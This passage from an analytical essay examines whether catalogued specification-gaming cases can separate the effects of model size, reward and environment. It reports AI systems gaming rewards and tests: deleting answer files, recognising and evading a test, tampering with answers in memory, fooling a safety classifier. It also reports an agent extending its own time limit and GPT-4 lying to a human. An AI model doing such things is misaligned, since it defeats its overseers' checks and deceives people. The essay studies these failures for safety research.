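The location of the fault also varies a good deal, as the pairs of goals in *Goal Misgeneralisation* show. Some evolved creatures pushed themselves into the floor and got free energy when the simulator pushed them out. The intended goal in this case is to maximise velocity, and the misspecified goal is to maximise velocity "in a physics simulator". The formula was correct, but the designers had assumed that the simulator would allow only movements that real physics allows. With Krcah's pole-flipping creatures, the simulator worked but the formula measured the wrong block.

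In the four data-or-test cases, the weak point was the experimenter's procedure. GenProg, which repairs programs by evolutionary search, had to make a program's output match the correct output stored in a file. It deleted the file and output nothing. In another case, a researcher wanted to stop mutations from making digital organisms replicate faster, so the system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating while it lasted.

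The location of the fault varies with the method. Of the 25 evolutionary entries, 13 exploited a simulator or other software, compared with 8 of the 30 reinforcement learning entries. The proportion is about the same in the evolutionary entries that came from Lehman and colleagues, who went looking for stories about bugs (7 of 14), as in the rest (6 of 11), so their paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps evolutionary search finds more bugs, or perhaps the people who used it wrote their own simulators more often. The list doesn't record how well anyone tested the software.

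Because some projects supply several entries, counting each project once leaves only 52 cases.

### What hardly varies

No entry gives the number of adjustable parameters in the system. The number would mean little for some entries, because the search that superimposed the carbon atoms was looking for an arrangement of atoms, and GenProg was looking for edits to a program. For the rest, we can infer from the date and the task that the models were small by current standards. Only one of the 62 entries involves a language model, from 2019, and Dharna and colleagues describe the Doom controller as "tiny". The inference about size applies to the group as a whole, and the list does not give enough information to rank the individual systems.

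Fifty of the rewards are hand-written, and at least nine of those are the score of an existing video game. Most look short, partly because the list describes each one in only a sentence or two. The Lego entry mentions only the height of the red brick's bottom face, although Popov and colleagues' full reward was much longer. The oscillator entry gives no formula, but Dharna and colleagues explain that the designers rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency near 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm. We can't tell how many of the other 48 hand-written rewards had parts that the summaries omit.

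The environment is narrow in 58 entries. It is broader for the language model, which could continue many different texts, and for Eurisko's search for useful rules. In two more entries it is unclear. One of these describes a weakness of a whole class of planning agents, which choose plans that pass through the parts of the world their learned model represents worst. Even when the task is narrow, the set of possible actions is not always closed. GenProg had one program to repair, but its edits could affect files outside that program, and the evolved circuits could respond to anything physical that reached them.

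The outcome doesn't vary at all, so the totals come with no comparison group of systems that behaved well.

### The entries that depart from the pattern

In a typical entry, reinforcement learning or evolution optimizes a small system for a hand-written score on one simulated task. An entry that differed in only one of these respects would be valuable because it would show that gaming can occur without that feature, but most exceptions differ in several respects at once.

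Eurisko is the oldest example. Besides claiming authorship of other rules, it designed fleets for a war-game competition called Trillion Credit Squadron, which it won two years in a row. One of its ideas was to spend the trillion credits on a very large number of stationary, defenceless ships. Eurisko was not a trained neural network, so the fleet example departs from the pattern in its method and has no model size to compare. Its reward (winning) and environment (one set of rules) are as simple as any on the list. It is also one of the weaker examples of gaming, because the goal of the competition was to design a winning fleet and Eurisko did so. *Goal Misgeneralisation* can count it as gaming only by adding to the intended goal that Eurisko should play within the "spirit of the game". The authorship example is clearer, because taking credit for a rule does nothing to make the rule useful,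 but its environment is different too.

PlayFun is Tom Murphy's program for playing Nintendo games. A companion program looks through a recording of a person playing and picks out values in the console's memory that tend to rise, such as the score or the position in the level. PlayFun then tries sequences of button presses, saving and restoring the state of the game, and keeps those that raise the values. It has no large learned model, and its reward is inferred from human play. In Bubble Bobble it died on purpose because dying moved its character to the starting point faster than walking. When it was about to lose a hockey game, it used a bug to make an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw. These two games and Tetris make three entries, but all three involve the same program and the same kind of reward. PlayFun's method and reward differ from those of the typical entry, but its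 environment is still narrow. It is a small counterexample to the idea that only a badly chosen formula gets gamed, since Murphy never wrote a formula for any particular game.

CycleGAN, a method for converting images from one style to another, is the only entry in which the system doesn't take actions or compete for survival. In the listed case, researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. Let G be the network that turns a photograph x into a map G(x), and F the network that turns a map into a photograph. Training reduces the difference between the original and the recovered photograph,

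difference = ‖F(G(x)) − x‖,

while another network, the discriminator, checks whether G(x) looks like a real map. A street map contains far less detail than a photograph, so the difference ought to stay fairly large. Chu and colleagues found that G was hiding the missing detail in the map as a faint, high-frequency pattern. Dharna and colleagues describe one photograph in which a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed a plain grey patch in that place, and F still put every dot back.

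CycleGAN's score combines a recovery formula, which is about as compact as a reward can be, with a learned judge, the discriminator. The case differs from the other examples in its method and type of task as well as its form of reward. It shows that gaming can happen without trial and error or evolution. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of a learned judge, because the hidden pattern satisfied both the formula and the discriminator at once.

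Six of the seven entries with learned rewards come closest to changing only the reward. Their agents and settings resemble those of other entries on the list, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge appears both with its own score as the reward and with a reward model. But the entries come from different groups using different algorithms, so they differ in more than the reward.

The remaining example, the seventh, is a text generator. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that people would like. A model of human preferences scored each text, and training was supposed to raise the score. Someone then accidentally reversed the score's sign while reorganising the code, so training lowered the score instead. The researchers explained that this would usually produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which measures how far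 the model's writing has moved from ordinary language. As a result, the model produced fluent text that was as obscene as it could make it.

This counts as specification gaming by the usual definition, but it is an unusual example. In the boat race, the proxy and the true reward mostly agree, because a boat that follows the course also hits targets. They diverge only when the boat finds the lagoon. In the text generator they disagreed from the first step of training, so the model didn't need to find a loophole. A smaller model, or one with a different preference score, would have gone wrong in the same direction. (*Goal Misgeneralisation* gives the misspecified goal as maximising positive human feedback, but that was the intended goal, and the bug reversed it.) The case also changes the model, the reward, the environment and the location of the fault all at once. It is the only one of the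 62 entries that involves a language model, and it provides almost no evidence about whether language models find loopholes.

The nine entries that appear only in the longer copy add six more language models and an image generator. In one of them, from 2017, Paulus and colleagues trained a summariser to maximise ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a human-written one. The model trained on ROUGE alone produced gibberish. This example is useful because it combines a language task with a compact reward, although the model must have been small by today's standards.

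Other additions are harder to classify. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisted to a user that 16 December 2022 was in the future, and *Goal Misgeneralisation* gives the chatbot's misspecified goal as predicting the likely next word. We don't know that insisting on this scored well on anything Microsoft trained for, so it may have been a plain error. The post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* describes a similar difficulty with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained on human ratings. If the raters would have preferred a polite refusal to a bad answer, the rewards were right and the model generalised badly; otherwise, the answer counts as specification gaming. The post predicts that such judgements will get harder as systems become more complicated, because it will be harder to gather and analyse the training rewards and to work out what the raters would have preferred. Krakovna's requirement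 that entries be "clearly hacks" is therefore easiest to apply to the simple systems that already fill the list.

### A newer collection

*AI Finds A Way*, published in August 2026, is the obvious place to look for more varied cases. Its five organisers, who include Krakovna and Lehman, call it a sequel to Lehman's paper. It contains 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers in several branches of machine learning. Sixteen are newly documented, and the rest come from published papers, interviews and posts.

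The organisers put out a call on social media and through their own networks, and wrote to researchers they thought might have a story, including some who had told them one over drinks at a conference. They asked for behaviour that had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and linked to a sample anecdote to show how surprising a story should be. They checked historical details with the people involved, but don't say how many submissions they rejected. They mostly excluded staged tests of whether a model will deceive or blackmail someone, preferring behaviour that turned up while researchers were working on something else. The stories are therefore more natural than many safety demonstrations, but they were selected in much the same way as those in the older lists.

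Of the 26 examples, 20 involve a system that exploited its score, its environment or an unstated constraint. Of the other six, four are admired strategies that surprised experts, such as AlphaGo's move 37 in Go, one is a useful discovery in quantum optics, and one is a remark by the language model Claude 3 Opus that it was probably being tested. Twelve of the 20 gaming examples involve no foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to other tasks). Six of these 12 are already on Krakovna's list, including the boat and the hovering hand.

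Most of the six new examples belong to the familiar cluster. In a benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units' health or shields. Some enemies' shields grow back, so killing a unit with health h and shield s straight away earns h + s, whereas wearing down the shield n times before the kill earns h + ns. The agents let the enemies recover and attacked them again. Other agents in the same benchmark left the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle for them.

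A hobbyist's Pokémon agent earned reward for seeing new screens, and it stayed in the first town watching flowers and water because their animation kept producing new screens. In a system called PAIRED, one program made tasks for two agents. Its reward was the first agent's score minus the second's, which was meant to produce tasks that only the first could do. When researchers let the program apply forces to a robot's joints, it seemed to tell the two agents apart and push the second one harder, though the researchers never fully worked out how.

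In a fifth case, a controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using coils meant for another purpose, which strained the machine. The remaining case is doubtful as an example of gaming because the researchers wanted variety. They removed a rule that ended each trial when a simulated humanoid fell, to see which ways of moving would appear, and it learned to glide along on its hips.

Eight cases involve a foundation model. Dharna and colleagues give no parameter counts for these models, so here too "large" refers to a type of model, not a measured size.

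| Case | Part played by the large model | Source of the score | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft | Plays the game | Hand-written check for items obtained | One game, with keyboard and mouse |
| NetHack | Supplies the training reward for another agent | Learned reward, plus a hand-written check for success | One game |
| ACES puzzles | Writes and labels programming puzzles | Labels from a language model | Free-form code |
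| Rainbow Teaming | Is the target of attack prompts | Learned classifier of unsafe answers | Free-form text |
| Wedding parties | Writes text | Learned measure of positive sentiment | Free-form text |
| FunSearch | Writes programs | Exact automatic check | One mathematical problem, free-form code |
| The AI Scientist | Plans and runs experiments | No single training score | Free-form code |
| GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker | Plans and writes messages | A tester's instructions | The web, through a human helper |

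In five of the eight examples, the model, the reward and the environment all differ from those of a typical entry on the old list. In one, a team at OpenAI trained a GPT model too hard on a learned measure of positive sentiment, and every story it continued turned into a wedding party. Once it ended the story it was given and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, whose team it was, suggested that a weak sentiment model predicts positive sentiment more confidently for weddings than for other happy events. This example differs from the boat race in having a bigger model, a learned reward and an open choice of text, and any of these differences could matter.

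ACES and Rainbow Teaming have the same problem. In ACES, a language model was supposed to fill an archive with puzzles requiring different programming skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, it added comments describing simple programs as needing advanced skills, and the labelling model labelled the programs accordingly. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model answer unsafely, and found prompts that made the classifier label safe answers unsafe. The AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper, tried to extend the two-hour limit on its experiments to four hours. It isn't clear what score, if any, this behaviour or GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker had been trained to raise.

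The new collection mainly adds a second cluster, of large models with learned or informal objectives in open settings. The three cases that lie between the clusters are the most informative in the paper.

FunSearch used a language model to write programs for a problem in combinatorics, and an exact automatic check scored the results, so the reward was as precisely defined as any on the old list. Even so, some programs returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and at least one found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it. Alex Novikov, who worked on the project, thinks that code is especially prone to this because a program can interfere with whatever runs it. If he is right, the range of possible actions is the important factor, although this case also differs from the older ones in the model used.

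In the NetHack case, researchers used a language model's judgments of what looks like progress to train a separate agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in a dungeon. The game's check reported success 40 percent of the time, which nobody had managed before, but the agent was staying on the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mold, which made it hallucinate. The monsters around it then kept changing appearance, and when one looked like the Oracle, the check counted the task as done. The fault was in a simple hand-written check of the old kind. Earlier algorithms had used the same environment without finding the fault, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance made the agent explore more deeply.

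The Minecraft case includes a comparison, which the older lists almost never have. OpenAI researchers trained a model on videos of people playing, then trained it further with rewards for obtaining certain items. A glitch in the recipe book could make an item appear in the inventory without the player crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it, and the model learned the trick. Another version of the model did not learn it. That version had been trained with a focus on the first few minutes of human games, when people gather wood and make basic tools. The game and the flaw in the reward were the same for both versions, but their earlier training differed. The researchers guess that the second version was less likely to learn the trick because it could already craft items properly.

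Dharna and colleagues conclude that foundation models "supercharge" the old failures. The NetHack example supports this conclusion, if the researchers are right about the deeper exploration. The Minecraft example is partly evidence against it, because the version with more relevant knowledge avoided the exploit. Dharna and colleagues add that a model that has learned to craft properly can abandon the exploit even after rediscovering it, since fake items keep the model from getting more valuable ones.

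## Why can the examples not separate model size, reward and environment?

The two versions of the Minecraft model are useful to compare because they differed only in their earlier training. To isolate the effect of model size, we would want a small and a large model with the same reward in the same environment. We would also want pairs that differ only in reward, and pairs that differ only in environment. The lists contain almost no such pairs because the three properties tend to change together.

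The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives a medical example of this problem. Suppose heart transplants lower the risk of dying, but doctors give most of the scarce hearts to the sickest patients. A researcher who compares patients with and without a transplant might find that those who had one die 1.1 times as often. That number combines the benefit of the operation with the poorer health of the people who had it, so a helpful treatment looks slightly harmful. If doctors chose patients at random, very sick people would be equally common in both groups, and their poorer health would no longer distort the comparison.

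The boat-racing program and a present-day coding agent are also hard to compare, because they differ in reward and environment as well as size.

### The eight cells

If we classify each model as small or large, each reward as compact or detailed, and each environment as narrow or broad, there are eight combinations. "Detailed" covers every reward that isn't compact, including learned rewards, rewards inferred from recorded play, and long hand-written ones. No entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a parameter count, so "large" has to mean a foundation model. The 2019 text generator therefore counts as large, although it is small by today's standards.

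The table places the 62 entries in these cells, along with the eight cases in *AI Finds A Way* that involve a foundation model.

| Model | Reward | Environment | *Specification Gaming Examples* | *AI Finds A Way*, large-model cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Compact | Narrow | 47 | 0 |
| Small | Detailed | Narrow | 11: six learned rewards or human judges, three PlayFun games, CycleGAN, Lego stacking | 1: NetHack |
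| Small | Compact | Broad | 1: Eurisko (authorship) | 0 |
| Small | Detailed | Broad | 0 | 0 |
| Large | Compact | Narrow | 0 | 1: Minecraft |
| Large | Detailed | Narrow | 0 | 0 |
| Large | Compact | Broad | 0 | 1: FunSearch |
| Large | Detailed | Broad | 1: Text generator | 5: wedding parties, ACES, Rainbow Teaming, The AI Scientist, GPT-4 and TaskRabbit |
| Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 2: Model-based planner, Superweapons | 0 |

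About three-quarters of the older list is in the cell for small models with compact rewards in narrow environments, and most of the rest is in the cell next to it. Some of these placements are debatable. The NetHack agent counts as small because the large model only supplied its reward, and The AI Scientist and GPT-4 had informal instructions instead of a detailed score. The count of 47 is probably too high, because some of the short summaries may leave out the details of long rewards. Requiring a closed set of actions would also remove the two evolved circuits and GenProg, the program-repair system, from the main cell.

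An entry can isolate one factor only if it differs from the main cell in that factor alone. Lego stacking comes close, since it used reinforcement learning on a simulated robot arm and differs mainly in the length of its reward. The six entries with learned rewards or human judges are nearly as close, but PlayFun, CycleGAN and Eurisko also differ in method.

The text generator and five of the eight newer cases differ from the main cell in model size, reward and environment all at once, so combining the two collections mostly gives two clusters in opposite corners of the grid.

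### Two rules that fit the same entries

Two people could read the older list and draw different general rules from it. One might conclude that any imperfect reward gets gamed (the any-flaw rule). The other might conclude that gaming needs a narrow environment (the narrow-environment rule), perhaps because a system that repeats one task thousands of times can settle into a trick that would be useless elsewhere.

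Both rules fit all 58 entries with narrow environments. The boat race, the Roomba, the pancake robot and the Tetris program each had an imperfect reward and a narrow environment, so none of them favours one rule over the other. A hundred more cases like these would make both readers more confident without bringing them closer to agreement.

The rules make opposite predictions for a large model with a detailed reward in a broad environment. For example, a company might train an assistant on many thousands of different tasks, with a reward model based on human judgements. The reward model will have flaws, so the any-flaw rule predicts gaming, while the narrow-environment rule predicts none. The two readers would therefore give the company opposite advice on how much to spend looking for gaming, even though both relied on the same 58 examples.

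The entries with broad environments should settle whether gaming needs a narrow environment, but there are few of them. A defender of that rule can dismiss the text generator, because a bug had reversed its reward and it didn't need to find a loophole. Eurisko's authorship trick and the model that turned every story into a wedding party are harder to dismiss. If "needs" means that gaming never happens in a broad environment, one clear case is enough to refute the rule.

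But the believer can still make a weaker claim, that gaming is much rarer in broad environments than in narrow ones. A few cases from broad environments are compatible with that. The any-flaw rule also needs weakening, because EleutherAI's Qwen models mostly failed to exploit the flaws in their checkers. The weaker rule is that gaming is about as frequent in broad environments as in narrow ones. These weaker claims are the ones that matter to the company, and they still support opposite advice.

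### What a regression could recover

Regression is the usual way to separate the effects of several factors. Suppose we knew the hack rate H of every project. Let M be 1 for a large model and 0 for a small one, D be 1 for a detailed reward and 0 for a compact one, and E be 1 for a broad environment and 0 for a narrow one. A simple model is

H = β₀ + β₁M + β₂D + β₃E + error.

Here β₀ is the expected hack rate of a small model with a compact reward in a narrow environment. β₁ is the expected change from using a large model with the reward and environment held fixed, and β₂ and β₃ are the corresponding changes for the other two factors.

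Now suppose that every project belongs to one of the two corner clusters, so that M = D = E throughout. The equation becomes

H = β₀ + (β₁ + β₂ + β₃)M + error.

The data determine only the sum of the three effects. If the hack rate is 30 percentage points higher in the large-model cluster, size might account for all 30 points, or the environment might. Size might also add 50 points and the environment 20, while the detailed reward subtracts 40. In that last case the detailed reward would greatly reduce gaming, but we couldn't tell. Lecture notes from the University of Chicago cover a related case, in which one column is the sum of two others. Setting that column's coefficient to zero and adding its old value to each of the other two coefficients leaves the predictions unchanged.

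When the columns are nearly but not exactly the same, which statisticians call collinearity, the regression gives an answer but an imprecise one. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures how much precision we lose. To get it for model size, we regress M on D and E and find R², the share of the variation in M that the other two factors account for. Then

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²).

If R² is 0.95, the VIF is 1/0.05 = 20. The variance of the estimated effect is then 20 times what it would be if M were unrelated to the other factors, and the standard error is about 4.5 times (√20) as large. We would need about 20 times as many projects to get the same precision.

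A few exceptions are enough to produce this situation. Suppose 160 projects differ only in model size and environment, with 79 small models in narrow environments, 79 large models in broad ones, one small model in a broad environment and one large model in a narrow one. R² between the two factors is then about 0.95, so the VIF is about 20. Separating size from environment depends heavily on the two exceptions, and if either was unusual in some other way, we would mistake that for an effect of size or environment.

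In *Collinearity isn't a disease that needs curing*, Vanhove (2021) simulated the loss of precision, using an outcome that depended on two predictors, with true effects of 0.4 and 1.9, plus random noise. Vanhove drew 10,000 samples of 50 observations with the predictors correlated at 0.98, which gives a VIF of about 25, and another 10,000 with uncorrelated predictors. With the correlated predictors, estimates of the 0.4 effect were right on average but varied much more, and many had the wrong sign. Vanhove argues that this is not a statistical fault, because the sample contains little information about the separate effects and the wide confidence intervals correctly reflect that. The remedy is more information, especially from cases where the predictors are less correlated. Penn State's *Reducing Data-based Multicollinearity* also suggests collecting data under different conditions, but mentions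 dropping one of the predictors as another option. Dropping the environment from our equation would give a more precise estimate for model size, but that estimate would include whatever the environment contributes.

Even mild overlap between explanatory variables can change a conclusion. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* (Johnston, Jones and Manley, 2017) examines the UK Independence Party's vote across constituencies in the 2015 British general election. On its own, deprivation was associated with a higher vote for the party, with a coefficient of 0.23. Adding the share of adults with few or no qualifications changed that coefficient to −0.41, even though the variance inflation factor (VIF) was only 1.96. Similarly, someone who looked at model size alone could find that large models game more, then find the opposite after accounting for the environment.

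For the older list itself, the VIF is surprisingly low. Using the 60 entries that we can place in the grid, the VIF for model size comes to about 2.1, which is below the 2.5 that Johnston and colleagues treat as a sign of considerable collinearity. But it would be a mistake to take comfort from this. The variance of the estimated effect of size is

variance = σ² / [S × (1 − R²)],

where σ² is the variance of the error and S measures how much model size varies, as the sum of the squared differences between M and its average. With 30 small and 30 large models, S would be 15. The list has 59 small systems and one large one, which makes S about 0.98. The variance is therefore about 15 times higher for lack of large models and twice as high again because of the VIF, or roughly 32 times higher in all. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, warns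 against judging a regression by its VIF without considering the other things that affect the variance. O'Brien was mainly defending regressions with VIFs of 10, 20 or 40, but the warning applies just as well to a low VIF. Here, the whole estimate would depend on the text generator, whose reward had the wrong sign.

All of this assumes that we know the hack rates, which we don't. The list includes only systems that gamed their objectives, so H would be 1 for every entry in a regression. The regression could then fit the data perfectly with β₀ = 1 and no effect from size, reward or environment, even if all three affect how often systems hack.

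### Cases of gaming with nothing to compare them to

Collecting only examples of specification gaming is what social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. *Thinking Clearly with Data* (de Mesquita and Fowler, 2021) gives the example of a town of 10,000 people where 500 fall ill. Health officials interview the sick and find that all 500 drank tap water the day before they went to hospital, but the 9,500 healthy people drank it too. Similarly, small models and hand-written scores may well have been common among systems that gamed their objectives because they were common throughout AI research in the 2010s.

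Experts have made this mistake too. Several scholars saw that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico grew quickly while their governments kept tight control over workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, scored a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, from 1 to 4 on labour repression. Across this set, growth tended to be slightly lower where repression was higher, and repression accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in growth. Geddes adds that this simple test doesn't disprove the theory, since other variables might be hiding a real effect. It does show that the five successful countries were never good evidence for the theory.

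*Specification gaming examples in AI* requires entries to be "clearly hacks", which excludes cases where no hack occurred. Better statistics won't recover the missing hack rates. Ecologists face the same problem when they have records of where people saw a species but not of where people looked and didn't find it. Hastie and Fithian (2013), in *Inference from presence-only data; the ongoing controversy*, argue that such records can't show how common a species is without unjustified assumptions.

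Ecologists often add a background sample, which describes the places where a species could have been. Something similar would help here. Suppose a researcher drew a random sample of AI projects from the same years and placed them in the eight cells, without finding out which had involved gaming. For any cell,

(hack rate in the cell) / (average hack rate) = (cell's share of the list) / (cell's share of all projects).

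The main cell has about three-quarters of the listed examples. If it also had three-quarters of all projects, its hack rate would be average. If it had only three-eighths of them, its rate would be twice the average. This calculation works only if gaming is equally likely to reach the list from every cell, which is doubtful. It would not give the actual rates, or any information about cells without projects. Still, counting the projects in each cell would be a relatively easy way to check whether the main cell has so many examples only because it has so many projects.

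### When is a comparison possible at all?

Researchers who study cause and effect have a formal condition for the gaps in the grid, called positivity or overlap. Let A be the treatment whose effect we want to know and L the other factors that we have to hold fixed. Positivity requires that

Pr(A = a | L = l) > 0

for every treatment a that we want to compare and every combination l that occurs in the population. In the transplant example, suppose doctors operated on every patient in critical condition. As *Causal Inference* explains, the data would then contain nothing about how critical patients do without a transplant.

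None of the older list's 47 entries with a compact reward and a narrow environment has a large model. The boat race is one of these settings, so we can't use the list to work out what a large model would have done in it. In the newer collection, Minecraft is the only case of a large model in such a setting.

Whether a gap can be filled depends on why it exists. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that are impossible from ones that are merely missing from the data. Researchers could train a large model on the boat race with existing methods, so that combination is merely missing. But a system that consists of 36 stored numbers can't operate as a general coding agent, so it has no rate of cheating at that job. The effect of size in a broad environment may therefore be undefined for the smallest systems. Researchers can compare only the sizes that work in both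 environments, as long as they don't apply the result to the sizes they left out.

Even if every cell were filled, the groups would also have to be exchangeable, meaning that they would have had the same average outcome if they had received the same treatment. Random assignment would meet this condition by design. The Montezuma's Revenge entries don't meet it, because the teams behind them differed in more than the reward.

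The treatment also has to be well defined. *Causal Inference* points out that if a man gains 20 kilograms, the effect on his heart may depend on whether he ate more or exercised less. "Using a larger model" is similarly vague, because a developer could add parameters and change nothing else, or could also train the model for much longer.

### The amount of optimisation

The grid leaves out the amount of optimisation, which is the number of attempts, training steps or generations that a system gets. Two projects in the same cell could differ a thousandfold in this respect.

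A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of hitting on an exploit, that attempts are independent, and that training always keeps an exploit once it finds one. The chance of finding it within n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an exploit, a run of 1,000 attempts has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. With the same model, reward and environment, that chance rises to about 63 percent in 100,000 attempts and nearly 100 percent in a million. Real training attempts aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, because each step builds on earlier ones, but a short run should still generally be more likely than a long one to miss a rare exploit.

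*Specification Gaming Examples* has no column for the amount of optimisation, and its entries give hints at most. One entry describes a simulated cheetah that spun until the numbers in its simulator overflowed. The example comes from a 2021 paper on optimising the settings of the training process, which adds a second layer of search on top of the training, but the entry doesn't mention how much of either took place. In the wedding-party example, the team thought it had trained its model too hard, so the amount of optimisation was part of the explanation.

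Adding the amount of training as a fourth factor would double the grid to 16 cells, and training is probably confounded with the other three. A small model in a simple simulator takes little compute to run, so researchers can give it millions of attempts. If gaming were more common in narrow environments, the cause might be the environment itself or the greater number of attempts systems get there. Larger models usually receive more training in total, although each attempt takes more compute, so it isn't obvious which way this would distort a comparison of sizes.

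### What one case can establish

Some claims don't need a comparison. For example, one well-documented case establishes that a system with a learned reward can game that reward. Similarly, *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health* points out that sightings of a plant pest can confirm that it has arrived.

The examples are fairly good evidence of where gaming is possible. Suppose gaming is either possible or impossible in each of the eight cells. That gives 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, and every cell with a genuine example halves the number. The older list has examples in four cells, which leaves 16 patterns. The newer large-model cases add two more cells, which leaves four. Excluding the text generator because of its bug doesn't change the count, since the wedding-party example is in the same cell. The only cells with no example in either collection are small models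 with detailed rewards in broad environments and large models with detailed rewards in narrow ones.

The claim that large models game their objectives more than small ones compares two hack rates, so testing it requires counts of runs with and without gaming, for models that are otherwise similar. An example in a cell shows only that the hack rate there is above zero, and the rate could be 0.01 percent or 90 percent. The two collections therefore come close to settling where gaming can happen, but they contain almost no evidence about where it is more common.

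A defender of the lists could argue that their variety makes up for this. Gaming has appeared in evolved creatures, trained game players, electronic circuits and a program that repairs other programs. If it doesn't depend on the method or the domain, the defender could say, there is little reason to expect it to depend on the size of the model.

The variety of the examples is evidence that gaming doesn't require a particular method. It makes the any-flaw rule more believable for small systems with compact rewards in narrow environments, including kinds that nobody has tried yet. But it can rule out a feature as a requirement only if that feature varies across the examples. Nearly all of them involve small models, narrow environments and imperfect rewards, so any of these could still be necessary.

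A forecast can go badly wrong when the cases behind it vary in some ways but not in others. De Mesquita and Fowler give the example of a researcher studying suicide attacks in 1986, who would have had 33 cases. The targets were American, Israeli and French, but Hezbollah had carried out essentially all of the attacks, in Lebanon. The researcher might have concluded that Islam was the common factor. The next year the Tamil Tigers, a secular separatist group in Sri Lanka, began what became the largest campaign of suicide attacks up to that time. The researcher could not have learned about attackers in other places from the variety of targets.

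I think the best argument for generalising from the lists to larger systems relies more on how training works than on the variety of the examples. Training favours whatever raises the proxy reward, and that description isn't limited to small models or narrow environments. This is a good reason to expect some gaming in other combinations of model size, reward and environment, but we can't use it to predict how much. The NetHack and Minecraft cases suggest that greater ability can lead to more gaming or to less. A broader environment might contain more loopholes, but each might be useful in only a few of the tasks.

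## What happened when researchers repaired the reward or the simulator?

Some of the anecdotes include a small experiment that avoids much of this confounding. A researcher noticed an exploit, changed the reward, the test or the simulator, and ran the same system again. Because the learner and the task stayed nearly the same, we can learn more from comparing the two runs than from comparing the boat race with a coding agent.

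### Repairs to evolved systems

Karl Sims scored his walking creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds, and tall, rigid ones did well by toppling over. A body whose centre of mass falls by a height h can gain a speed of up to about √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims stopped creatures from scoring this way by letting each body settle before scoring began, which reduces h to nearly zero.

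Sims's swimmers and jumpers exploited the simulator. The swimmers twitched small body parts so fast that errors in the simulated physics built up and pushed them along. The jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air. After Sims patched these bugs, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Peter Krcah first scored jumping by the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then switched to the height reached by the block that had started lowest. A motionless tower scores almost nothing on this measure, but the pole-flipping creatures exploited it. Lehman and colleagues don't mention a third version of the score.

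Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, within their lifetimes, which items were food and which were poison. The researchers reassigned the items every generation so that evolution couldn't build in the answers. But food and poison always alternated, so networks with almost no connections did very well by ignoring the item and doing the opposite of whatever had been right last time. Randomising the order solved the problem, because that strategy is right only about half the time when equal amounts of food and poison appear in random order.

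Charles Ofria tried two repairs after his digital organisms stopped replicating during a test, and the second worked. The organisms replicated faster by performing certain tasks, and they could recognise the test because it always used the same inputs. Ofria first gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms began performing the tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 percent chance of looking slow during the test, and it could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria then tracked replication rates along each family line in the normal environment and removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This worked because there was no longer a separate test to evade. Dharna and colleagues end their retelling with the organisms playing dead and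 mention neither repair.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. The search found very low energies by putting every atom at the same point, so the physicists changed the model to forbid that. The next search also found very low energies, but by breaking a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

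GenProg, the program-repair system, got past several kinds of test. Researchers had it fix a faulty sorting program and checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which is never out of order. When one candidate program deleted the file of correct answers, other candidates got perfect scores too, because the file was missing for all of them. In another project, researchers limited processor time to prevent runaway computation, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours "eventually" led to properly repaired programs in all these cases, but they don't say how many attempts this took.

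In the video game NERO, players put up walls to teach their evolving robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them walk up the walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots went around the walls.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with simulated soft robots. Their simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots shrank to a few cells, and the longer steps let them sink slightly into the ground and gain extra energy when the simulator pushed them back out. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

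### Repairs in the newer collection

Dharna and colleagues describe several repairs that worked the first time. Raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen got the Pokémon agent away from the flowers. Visual depth cues helped people judge whether the robot hand was holding the object. The fusion researchers took the auxiliary coils away from their controller and retrained it, and it then kept the plasma stable without straining the machine. The ACES team hid the comments in each puzzle from the labelling model, so the labels had to depend on the code. The Rainbow Teaming researchers replaced the classifier's score with a comparative judge, which was harder to fool.

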